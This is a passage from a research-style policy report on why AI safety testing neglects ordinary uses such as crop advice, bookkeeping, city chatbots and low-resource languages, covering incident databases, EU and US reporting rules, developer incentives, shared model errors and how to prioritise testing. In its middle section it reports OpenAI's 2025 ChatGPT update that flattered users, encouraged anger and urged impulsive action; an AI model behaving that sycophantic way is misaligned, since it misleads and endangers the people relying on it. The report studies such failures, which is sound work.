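By these estimates, total harm rose but harm per conversation fell considerably. Someone relying on the database would see a sixfold rise in incidents and conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous. The estimates are rough, and after allowing for uncertainty, the team put the probability that use was growing while the harm rate fell at only 59%.

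Dividing 12 by 4 million would not give a reporting rate. The AIID is meant to record actual or narrowly avoided harm, and a poor reply doesn't always lead to either. In addition, three of the 12 incidents were reports of safety tests, and three more were general accounts covering many users. Still, the example shows that a change in the number of incidents can reveal little about a change in risk.

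Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the press to the AIID, and that almost all of those come from English-language reports. The press also favours surprising or controversial stories. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, warns that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. A mistake by ChatGPT is more likely to make the news than the same mistake by a local accounting product.

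*Incident* normally means a single event, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that harms which accumulate gradually, without such an event, are unlikely to appear in the databases. In AccountingBench, for example, the company accounts became less accurate each month, but no single day's error would have been newsworthy. Atherton and McGregor also expect the AIID to underrepresent harms that occur inside private organisations or "as ordinary administration", which describes a lot of bookkeeping and municipal work.

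These are mostly researchers' descriptions of weaknesses in their own data. They are strong evidence that under-reporting is common, but none of the researchers measured how many farming, tax or permit cases the databases had missed.

### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could uncover cases that journalists never hear about, but the existing AI laws mostly address other kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had laws requiring reports of AI incidents.

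The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" systems, a legal category based largely on what the system is for, must report to national authorities. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report to the EU's AI Office, but this second duty doesn't cover businesses that use those models. Neither the national authorities nor the AI Office has to publish the reports.

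As adopted in 2024, the Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, but not systems for crop advice or bookkeeping. The first duty could therefore apply to a city that used AI to refuse someone a housing benefit, but probably not to one that used it to refuse a café permission for outdoor tables. A company that built a farm chatbot would generally have no duty to report, even if someone was poisoned by following the chatbot's advice. The developer of the underlying model might have to report the poisoning, but would first have to hear about it.

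The harm must also be serious. The 2024 text covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A European farmer who lost ten hectares of sesame could argue that the loss was serious harm to property. A modest tax penalty would almost certainly not qualify. Mengesha and colleagues think the definition excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

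California's law and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, are narrower. They apply to a handful of leading AI developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Ordinary crop losses and tax errors fall far below California's $1 billion threshold for damage. Neither law requires incident reports to be public.

None of these thresholds depends on the language of a conversation, but the language may affect whether a company learns of the harm. A developer with no Hausa-speaking staff could fail to recognise that a complaint in Hausa describes an incident. The laws also wouldn't have helped Wu, who farms in China.

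### Could few reports mean little harm?

AI may rarely do serious harm in these fields. The AIID includes small losses, such as Yusuf's loss of $109, whose entry is based on a single news report from Nigeria. Wu's story from China reached the international technology press within weeks, which suggests that editors are keen on stories about AI ruining crops. If chatbots were destroying fields every week, the database would probably contain more than one case by now. Many users may also catch bad advice before acting on it, because they know details of their land or accounts that the chatbot lacks.

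A single report is more reassuring when harms are more likely to be reported. If one in ten crop losses like Wu's reached the AIID, one report would suggest about ten losses, with a 95% upper limit of about 47. If only one in 10,000 did, one report would suggest about 10,000 losses, with an upper limit of about 47,000. Nobody knows which reporting rate is closer to the truth.

People may also become less likely to report a harm as it becomes more common. The press would cover the first farmer to lose a crop because of a chatbot, but probably not the fiftieth. The number of reports could then level off while the damage keeps growing.

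Researchers could get better evidence by looking for harm instead of waiting for reports of it. They could pick a random sample of farmers who had asked a chatbot about pesticides, visit them a few weeks later, and record what they sprayed and what happened to the crop. Because crops also fail without AI, they would compare these farmers with similar ones who hadn't used a chatbot. The small number of incident reports would be reassuring if the chatbot users had no more crop failures than their neighbours. If they had many more, and none of those failures had reached a database, under-reporting would better explain why there are so few reports.

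Tax offices and cities could do something similar with records they already keep. A tax office could ask a sample of small firms with corrected returns whether AI had produced the original figures, and ask firms whose returns were right the same question. A city could check how often officials overturn AI-assisted refusals on appeal, compared with refusals staff made without AI. It would also have to contact some people who asked a chatbot about a permit and never applied, because they don't appear in the appeals.

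Epidemiologists can use two independent lists of harms to estimate how many cases are on neither. Suppose that crop insurers know of 40 losses linked to AI advice, agricultural officers know of 50, and ten appear on both lists. The officers caught ten of the insurers' 40 cases, or a quarter. If they also caught a quarter of all cases, there were about 200 in total, of which 120 are on neither list. This method is poorly suited to the AIID and the OECD monitor because both rely on the news. A case that no journalist covered would probably be missing from both, so the estimate would be too low.

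## What decides where testing effort goes?

AI developers have the most reason to test for failures that affect their sales, reputation or legal compliance. Researchers tend to prefer tasks that software can grade, and governments have told their testing bodies to focus on security threats. Crop advice, small firms' accounts and everyday questions in Hausa meet few of these criteria. Some of these influences on testing are much better documented than others.

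### What developers say about their motives

To supplement their audit of AI evaluations, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025: five from companies, two from non-profits, two from universities and one from a civil-society organisation. An interviewee who works on model design at an American company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

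By that standard, a test of farming advice is hard to justify. Farmer.Chat costs less than half a US dollar per farmer per year, so serving a million farmers costs less than $500,000 a year. The model's supplier receives only part of that.

This is one person's account, but other interviewees partly supported it. One said that companies run evaluations to comply with regulations and reduce their risks. An academic said that companies concentrate on toxic language because they worry about their reputations, and pay less attention to whether a model works equally well for different groups. Another company employee explained this focus differently, saying that offensive content is easier to define and measure than most social harms.

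Ten people are too few to show which motive matters most. The researchers found them through professional contacts, and all ten worked in North America or Europe. The questions were about social impacts such as bias and environmental harm, so the answers may not apply to pesticide doses or tax returns.

The decline in environmental reporting is better evidence that incentives matter. Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail developers gave about environmental costs when they released a model. The average fell from 2.25 out of 3 for four models from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for 11 models from the same quarter of 2025. Developers already knew how to report these costs, so technical difficulty can't easily explain the drop. One interviewee said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies didn't want to look bad. Companies may still measure their energy use privately,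 but the scores cover only what they publish.

Strauss and colleagues suggest a similar problem with research on AI products already in use. A company that publishes evidence of a serious fault in its own product may lose customers or attract regulators. This is plausible, but their count of papers can't show how many studies companies avoided or kept private.

Business interests can also lead to more testing, as they have in bookkeeping. Money in a field isn't enough by itself, since the big AI companies have published little on medicine or finance. Specialised businesses that can win customers by showing where general-purpose models fail may help more.

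### What a good test costs

Wang and colleagues attribute the benchmarks' heavy focus on programming to how easy its tasks are to mark, but they inferred this from which jobs the benchmarks cover and didn't ask the people who built them. Another possible reason they mention is that an AI agent that can write software can use that software to help with many other kinds of work.

Their figures show that a large benchmark can cover few kinds of work. WebShop, which tests agents in a simulated online shop, has 12,251 tasks but covers only two of the 23 job families. GDPval, a set of professional tasks from OpenAI, covers 11 with 220 tasks. A computer can produce thousands of variations on a shopping task, but adding a new profession requires someone who knows what good work in it looks like.

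The benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers. They largely leave out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. A farm adviser, for example, has to find out which crop has yellow leaves, and a bookkeeper has to ask what a strange payment was for.

Few of the teams behind the tests in this report give their budgets or the hours they worked, but their methods show which steps people had to do.

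| Test | Size | Main human work | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Accounting | 160 tasks | 42 accounting experts wrote the tasks and about 14 criteria for each | AI grader |
| DG-EVAL (farming) | 1,197 questions | Four agricultural experts corrected draft answers | AI compares the facts |
| CIVI (government) | 4,097 questions | Two researchers checked every question an AI had written | Software compares the selected options |

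Extending a farming test to a new region takes many hours of expert work because pests, rules and languages differ. A programming test can run anywhere without this extra work. If two agronomists each spend 20 minutes on each of 200 pesticide questions, the total is about 133 hours, or more than three weeks of full-time work for one person. Ten regions would need about 1,330 hours, and some answers would be out of date within a few years.

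Running a test can also be expensive. In one version of APEX-Accounting, running Claude Fable 5 cost about $32 per task. At that price, running all 160 tasks eight times would cost about $41,000 for a single model. A university department or farming charity could easily decide to run each task only once, and would then miss the inconsistency that repeated runs reveal.

Cost is becoming a weaker excuse for some gaps. AI drafted questions for CIVI from government web pages, and it could do the same with pesticide labels or town permit rules. People would still have to check the questions, but that is much faster than writing thousands of them. Finding out what a farmer does with an AI's answer is still expensive, because somebody has to visit the farm.

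### What counts as high-risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act will require developers of "high-risk" systems to make sure the systems are accurate and to assess and reduce their risks. This could lead to a lot of testing, but only for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) name the eight areas the list covers: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only specific uses within each area are high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Essential Services*, a page of Commission examples, illustrates this for public services. The table shows how the list and examples apply to this report's four uses.

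| Use | High-risk | Outside the list or exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | No listed use covers crop advice | A chatbot's spraying plan |
| Bookkeeping | Scoring an individual's creditworthiness | Keeping accounts, or scoring a company from its balance sheet |
| Municipal services | Deciding who gets benefits or social housing, and ranking emergency calls | Matching residents to support services without judging eligibility, and transcribing emergency calls |
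| Low-resource languages | No separate category | Translating an application for benefits |

A general information chatbot like MyCity would probably fall outside the high-risk list. A chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular benefit claim would be high-risk, because the caseworker may rely on it to approve or refuse the claim. If a city chatbot wrongly told the same person not to apply, the result could be just as bad, but the city wouldn't have made a decision about her.

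The exemption for translation is more worrying for speakers of low-resource languages. The Commission reasons that translating an application is a necessary step but doesn't decide whether the applicant qualifies. That makes sense if the translation is accurate. If the software changes "I can't work" to "I don't work", a caseworker who can't read the original may refuse the claim without noticing the mistake.

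Small firms get little protection from the rules on credit. A bank's system for assessing companies isn't on the high-risk list if it isn't meant to evaluate individuals' finances. Under the draft guidelines, a system that scores a sole trader using only business data isn't on the list either. An AI bookkeeper's mistake could therefore make a shop look insolvent and lead the bank's AI to turn down its loan, without either system counting as high-risk.

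### Why farming is unlikely to join the list soon

The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if that use falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. None of the areas covers ordinary crop advice, so the EU would probably have to change the law itself to add it. The Commission doesn't have to review the areas until August 2028.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes its first review of the list. The Commission consulted EU countries, received 547 responses from organisations and members of the public, and examined 3,791 entries from the OECD's incident monitor. It rejected a suggestion to add certain systems used in livestock farming because they didn't seem as risky as the uses already listed. One country wanted to add systems that help decide on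 permits, such as permits to drive or handle chemicals. The Commission found "scant evidence" for this but promised to keep monitoring the matter.

The Commission acknowledges that incident databases are incomplete, but relying on them even partly could make a testing gap last longer. If nobody reports the harm from a use of AI, the Commission has less reason to list that use. Developers then have no legal duty to test it, so the evidence that might support listing it may never appear. The Commission could break this cycle by paying for a small study of an unlisted use before deciding that the evidence is too weak to justify listing it.

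### Rules that don't apply yet

Even the listed uses don't have to meet these requirements yet. The rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in May the EU passed a law postponing them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery start in August 2028. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

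The same law simplifies obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. This should make it cheaper for a small company to build a tool for town councils, but it could also mean the tool gets less testing than a large company's would.

American state AI laws are also new. Colorado passed a broad one in 2024 but never put it into effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026. The new law is narrower and takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

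Colorado's amended AI law will require banks to tell customers when AI affects decisions about them, show them the data behind a refused loan or account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). These rights help people after a bad decision, but they don't require banks to test the system first. The law covers automated decisions, so it probably won't apply to a chatbot that advises a farmer on what to spray.

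Enforcement may also be light at first. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants at least another year to comply. Its submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), notes that Colorado's attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", so an unintentional violation caused by a small firm's software would be a low priority.

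Older laws still apply to people who follow AI advice. US law prohibits using a pesticide in a way that conflicts with its label, and it holds taxpayers responsible for what they put on their returns. These laws give farmers and shop owners a reason to check a chatbot's answer, but don't require the company behind the chatbot to test it. EU consumer law bans misleading claims about products, but a farmer who uses a service for business usually doesn't count as a consumer.

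New AI laws therefore can't explain much of the current pattern of testing in farming, bookkeeping or municipal services. Some developers may be preparing for the rules early, but the laws' effect on public services should become clearer after December 2027.

### Do lawsuits and headlines change what companies test?

Strauss and colleagues argue that lawsuits are a useful guide to which AI risks need research. Their examples include claims that Character.ai's chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and nearly 30 copyright cases against AI developers. They also complain that companies respond too little. After the Character.ai suits, Meta loosened its restrictions on romantic role-play with its own chatbots.

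OpenAI's response to a similar case was more encouraging. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. Two months later, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance on chatbots and a wider range of mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. The timing suggests that the lawsuit and its publicity played a part, though OpenAI was already working on the problem.

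State attorneys general in the United States brought further suits in 2026, mainly over consumer chatbots. These suits probably give companies more reason to test how chatbots treat children and distressed users. They are likely to have little effect on testing for farming or bookkeeping, unless courts decide that a general promise of safety also covers bad practical advice. A company facing that risk would have good reason to test its chatbot's advice on pesticide doses.

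Lawmakers seem to respond to the same kinds of harm. Colorado has passed a separate chatbot safety law, and the European Commission plans to monitor AI companions and mental-health chatbots. The EU law that postponed the high-risk rules also added bans covering sexual deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated child abuse images. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the high-risk rules, which protect people who need accurate decisions about their benefits.

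Like incident reports, lawsuits are a poor guide to harms that are small, scattered or hard to trace. A $300 tax penalty, for example, isn't worth a lawyer's fee. Some officials, like New York's small-business commissioner, may not expect to be sued and so have one less reason to test a city chatbot carefully.

### Everyone can expect someone else to do it

Developers pass much of the responsibility for testing to the organisations that use their models. In its terms, OpenAI tells customers to check whether answers are accurate and suitable for their purpose. Its October 2025 usage policies also forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, which include finance and essential government services but not farming.

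A good argument for this arrangement is that the organisation that chooses to give local advice is better placed to check it. Reuel and colleagues also expected sector-specific rules to cover such products, and cited the AI Act. That expectation is reasonable for medical devices but wrong for crop advice.

Small deployers often lack the staff to test models, and they also lack information. Strauss and colleagues note that developers keep their usage logs, internal test results and reports of safety failures largely to themselves. A bookkeeper may therefore be unable to find out whether the developer has already seen the model invent invoices when other customers used it.

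A test can also take more work than it is worth to any one small customer, even when it would be worth doing for all of them together. Suppose 1,000 accounting firms use the same software, and a proper test takes 100 hours. If every firm ran the test, they would spend 100,000 hours finding mostly the same errors. Each firm would rather wait for another to do it, so perhaps none does. The software company could test once for everyone, but it has less reason to if its customers never ask for the results.

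Size alone doesn't explain which organizations test their AI systems. New York City had far more money than most deployers, but it could show auditors little evidence of its early testing of MyCity. Digital Green, a non-profit, built one of the most detailed farming tests available. It employs agronomists who review answers as part of their normal work, which probably made the test much easier to build.

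These are individual cases, and a survey of small firms, charities and councils would be better evidence. It could cover what they tested before launch, who did the testing, and whether they thought the developer had already done it.

### What governments and charities pay for

Government testing bodies could fill some of these gaps, but the British and American governments have directed theirs mainly toward security risks. In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus its national security evaluations on demonstrable risks, such as those involving cybersecurity,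 biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Crop advice and questions about parking permits fall outside these priorities. Fraud is relevant to bookkeeping, but testing whether AI can help a criminal forge invoices wouldn't show whether it adds up invoices correctly. Languages have received somewhat more attention. The UK took part in the Singapore-led safety test in ten languages, though that test mostly covered misuse.

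Charitable foundations pay for some of the work that governments and AI companies leave out. The Rockefeller Foundation funds Digital Green, which tests its own farm adviser. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the study by Strauss and colleagues. Foundations can support work that will never make a profit, but relying on them makes coverage depend on what a few donors care about. A donor that pays for a chatbot may also want it to do well in testing.

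Testing for low-resource languages relies on scattered efforts by public institutes, academics and competition entrants. Inuwa-Dutse's work on Hausa, for example, was a contest entry. A contest can reveal a problem cheaply, but it doesn't pay anyone to check whether the next model has fixed it.

Outside researchers also tend to study famous models. Reuel and colleagues found that independent testers gave the most attention to American models, then Chinese ones, and they think popularity is the main reason. They chose models partly for their prominence, which may exaggerate the pattern. If they are right, a small model that a local organisation trains for Swahili-speaking farmers will get little independent testing, even if those farmers have no better option.

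### Which explanations hold up?

The remits of government testing bodies are the best-documented cause, because governments have published them. There is good evidence that a preference for easily marked tasks influences capability testing, but nobody has done the same analysis for safety tests. The interviews, the decline in environmental reporting and the many accounting tests built by companies with products to sell show that commercial motives matter, but not how much.

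Lawsuits and divided responsibility plausibly affect where testing effort goes, but this is much less certain. The evidence on lawsuits is a single example, OpenAI's new mental-health tests. The evidence on divided responsibility comes from contract terms, which show who is supposed to test a product but not who actually does.

These causes are hard to separate in farming because nearly all of them discourage testing. Farmers bring in little money, good answers depend on local experts, the EU's list leaves out crop advice, and few farmers sue. Decisions about public benefits are a better case to study. They also bring in little money, but many of the answers can be checked against written rules, and the EU will start to require safeguards in December 2027. If tests of benefits systems multiply around that date while tests of city information chatbots don't, the law will be the most likely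 reason.

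## Is it a mistake to concentrate testing on high-profile risks?

Severe risks reasonably get the largest share of testing, but giving ordinary uses almost none is much harder to justify. A model that passes general safety tests can still give dangerous advice, and one mistake can reach every user of a popular model. The right balance depends on how much harm another test would prevent, and there are no good figures for that in farming, bookkeeping or local government.

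### The case for concentration

The argument for focusing on dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks combines five claims:

- Severe harms are vast, and nobody can undo them.
- A model that is safe in general will also be safe in ordinary uses.
- Better models will make fewer mistakes everywhere, even without special tests.
- The mistakes that remain will be small, local and easy to correct.
- Only developers and governments can test for severe risks, so they shouldn't spend their limited time on anything else.

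Even someone who believes that severe harms are vast has reason to want crop advice tested, unless they are also fairly confident that ordinary mistakes will be rare or harmless.

### How large are the severe risks?

The best estimates come from expert forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. That increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

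Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030. The institute then tested OpenAI's o3 model with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that the model had reached that level by April 2025. Without the test, policymakers might have assumed they had five more years.

The experts also thought safeguards would help. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. The difference amounts to at least 850 expected deaths a year, though testing AI models could account for only part of it.

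These are judgments about an event with few precedents, from people who had just misjudged the speed of AI progress, so the true risk could be much lower or higher. Even so, the judgments are a strong reason to test models for bioweapons risks before release.

### Does general safety carry over to ordinary users?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users. The company also tested for invented facts, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no launch test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

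A model can refuse every request about nerve gas and still agree with a farmer who wants to double his pesticide dose. One OpenAI update showed that a large developer's safety tests could miss a fault in how the model treated ordinary users. This is a single case, and OpenAI said afterwards that it would let problems such as invented facts and unreliable behaviour block a launch.

*Safe for Whom?* examined another way general safety ratings can mislead. In one of its examples, a user asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event, and the chatbot suggests eating fewer calories and exercising more. That advice is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

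The researchers wrote 48 questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might be poor, ill and socially isolated. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), both with and without seeing a description of the user.

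| What the grader knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
| Low-vulnerability user | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
| Medium-vulnerability user | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
| High-vulnerability user | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

The ranges cover the three models' average scores. Advice that scored as safe for a generic user scored as somewhat unsafe for the most vulnerable users and slightly safer for the least vulnerable.

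A second experiment tested whether it would help if users told the chatbot more about themselves. The researchers added one, three or five personal facts to each question. Even with five, the score for highly vulnerable users rose only from about 3 to almost 4. People said they would mention nearly the same facts that professionals considered most relevant, so the users' choice of facts wasn't the main problem.

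The size of the gap is uncertain because nobody compared the AI grader's scores with those of human experts. A grader that reads a long list of someone's troubles might mark down almost any advice. The study also didn't test whether good results on bioweapons tests predict good everyday advice. It still gives a reason to distrust a single safety score, particularly for poor farmers or people applying for benefits. Safe behaviour also carries over imperfectly between languages, as the much lower refusal rates in Swahili and Yoruba show.

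### Will better models solve the problem?

Better models make fewer mistakes, and scores on accounting and tax tests have risen quickly. But the best models still fail many of the tasks in those tests, and the strongest model in the September 2026 test of government questions got more than a fifth wrong. Total harm can also grow if use rises faster than the error rate falls, as in the earlier estimates of harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm.

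The remaining errors may be hard to catch because different models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, since question writers include tempting wrong answers that people would also choose.

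*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted a shared failure rate of only 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%, and mistakes in the answer key may explain some of the failures.

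Neither study covered crop advice or bookkeeping. If the pattern holds there, a farmer who checks one chatbot's answer against another's will get less protection than he expects. General progress would reduce the number of errors, but someone would still need to look for the ones that all the leading models share.

### One mistake on thousands of farms

Suppose that 10,000 farmers in a district, each with one hectare, ask the same model how much fertiliser to use. If the model's errors are unrelated and typically about 20 kg too high or too low, they mostly cancel out, and the district uses about 2 tonnes more or less than it should. If the model instead tells every farmer to use 10 kg too much, each farmer's error is smaller, but the district uses 100 tonnes too much.

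Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, describes this mathematically. If all *n* farms use one model, the expected squared error of their average recommendation is

**ρr + (1 − ρ)r ÷ n**

Here *r* is the expected squared error on a single farm, and *ρ* is the share of it that comes from a mistake common to all farms. That shared part stays the same as more farms join, while the rest shrinks towards zero. If *ρ* is 0.25, at least a quarter of the squared error remains however many farms use the model.

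A shared mistake doesn't always cause more total damage than separate ones. If over-fertilising costs each farmer $20, 10,000 farmers lose $200,000 whether they share one mistake or each make their own. Shared mistakes are worse when the losses compound, for example when all the extra fertiliser runs into one river, or when every farm in a district fails and no neighbour has food to spare.

One remedy is to give different farms different models. Belgaid estimated that this would reduce a combined measure of private and collective loss by 11–42% across five Moroccan cereal systems, while limiting the average loss of accuracy. These figures are based on assumptions about how much of the error is shared and how much loss it causes, not on measurements of real harm. The benefit also depends on the models making different mistakes. It fell to 1–16% when Belgaid assumed a correlation of 0.5 between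 the models' shared errors, and almost disappeared at 0.95.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) are less worried about everyone using the same system. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which is mainly about hiring, they argue that a single algorithm may make discrimination and other faults easier to find and remove. The same could be true of crop advice, where one good test of a model used on 10,000 farms could protect all of them.

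But the test has to be able to detect the mistake. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI graders provided only about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues found that an AI grader tends to accept wrong answers that it would also have given. An agronomist should therefore check at least a sample of the answers.

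### How easily can someone correct a mistake?

OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT flatter users shows how dangerous a shared fault can be and how easily one can be fixed. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

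Users easily notice flattery. A wrong dose for an uncommon crop would affect far fewer people, and a tax error might go unnoticed for a year. OpenAI could probably correct either error as quickly as flattery, but only after somebody had found it.

Some small errors also do damage that a software update can't repair. Britain's Post Office used accounting software called Horizon, which wrongly showed money missing from local branches. Hundreds of the sub-postmasters who ran these branches were wrongly prosecuted over the shortfalls. According to the BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*, an official inquiry found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that more than 13 may have killed themselves. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* also describes bankruptcies and serious illness, and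 notes that some people were held liable for only small sums.

The Horizon scandal shows that the harm from an accounting error depends heavily on what people do with the figures. The Post Office trusted the software over the people running its branches. A tax office or bank that trusted an AI system in the same way could also ruin a business over a minor error. Horizon wasn't AI, so the scandal isn't evidence of how often AI bookkeeping goes wrong.

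### When an ordinary failure becomes a disaster

Whether a risk is ordinary or severe may depend on where the failure happens. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, argue that weak infrastructure can turn a manageable failure into mass harm. They divide risk into a *hazard* (the source of danger), a *vulnerability* (a weakness that lets the danger cause harm) and *exposure* (the contact between the two).

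Suppose a medical chatbot recommends the wrong treatment for an infection. In a well-staffed hospital, a doctor may notice. But sub-Saharan Africa has only 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the World Health Organization's target for universal health coverage. If hundreds of clinics use the same chatbot during an outbreak, there may be nobody to catch the mistake before it spreads. A safeguard that depends on a person watching the system can also fail when the power or internet connection goes out, and only 40% of health facilities in the region have reliable electricity.

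Ireri and colleagues would count a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost 5% of a country's GDP. Five percent of GDP is about $180 billion in Britain, close to the thresholds that large AI developers use, but $6.5 billion in Kenya and about $41 million in São Tomé and Príncipe. A loss of $200 billion would be 6% of Britain's annual output but about 150% of Kenya's, so a fixed threshold in the hundreds of billions excludes losses that would devastate a smaller country.

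By this standard, bad farm advice could in principle become a severe risk. In a country where farming makes up 25% of GDP, an error that cut the whole harvest by 20% would cost 5% of GDP. For losses to reach that level, nearly all farmers would have to follow the same advice, or fewer farmers would have to lose a larger share of their crops.

The figures on electricity and health workers show that many services have little capacity to absorb mistakes. Ireri and colleagues argue that AI failures would spread through these services, but they tested no models and describe no case in which this has happened. The argument is still plausible enough to justify trying some tests with simulated power cuts and missing staff.

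The proposed definition of severe risk would not give every local mistake the same attention as a bioweapon, because it covers only harm that is sudden and depends on advanced AI. A thousand deaths spread over a decade would fall outside it. Most of the harms that farmers, bookkeepers and residents face also build up slowly, so the new definition would cover only a few of them.

### Where should the next test go?

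A sensible rule is to spend the next unit of effort wherever it would prevent the most expected harm:

**harm prevented = expected harm × share of it that the next round of testing removes**

In an invented example, a severe risk has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, which is 10 expected deaths a year. People also have 20 million consultations a year with ordinary chatbots, which cause one death per million consultations, or 20 deaths a year. Based on expected deaths alone, the ordinary risk should come first. The severe risk should come first if testing is much better at reducing it.

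| | Severe risk | Ordinary mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 20 |
| Share removed by the next round of testing | 50% | 5% |
| Deaths prevented a year | 5 | 1 |

Further rounds of severe-risk testing may prevent fewer deaths. If each one halves the remaining risk, the second round prevents 2.5 deaths a year, the third 1.25 and the fourth about 0.6. The first three rounds should therefore go to the severe risk and the fourth to ordinary mistakes. If each round on ordinary mistakes removes 5% of what remains, the next ten rounds should all go to them. It can therefore be right to concentrate on severe risks at first but a mistake to continue, even if the severe risk is still more frightening.

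If the severe risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, the average is about 1 in 200, which gives 50 expected deaths a year instead of 10. Being unsure whether a risk is ten times higher or lower is therefore a reason to take it more seriously. The same uncertainty about the death rate per consultation also raises expected deaths from ordinary mistakes about fivefold, from 20 to 101. But researchers can reduce the uncertainty about ordinary mistakes fairly cheaply by following up with a sample of users, whereas they can't observe a sample of engineered epidemics.

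Many people think 10,000 deaths at once are worse than 10,000 separate ones, because a catastrophe can also destroy the institutions that help survivors recover. Others think each death should count equally. In this example, counting catastrophic deaths twice as heavily would justify one extra round of severe-risk testing before moving on, and counting them ten times as heavily would justify three. A risk to humanity's survival could justify far more, because it would also threaten everyone who might live later.

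The biosecurity experts estimated a 1.5% annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths, or at least 1,500 expected deaths a year, which is 150 times the severe risk in this example. If that estimate is roughly right, severe risks warrant many more rounds of testing before ordinary uses get their first. No similar estimate exists for deaths from everyday AI advice, so nobody can complete the comparison with real numbers.

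Researchers can roughly estimate the cost of less serious harms. Yu and colleagues combined a benchmark's failure rate with estimates of how often harmful prompts occur and how much the resulting harm costs. Under typical assumptions, they estimated a medium-sized platform's yearly liability at around $10,000. A similar calculation for a bookkeeping service might show that its errors cost too little to justify an expensive test.

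### Do the two kinds of testing compete?

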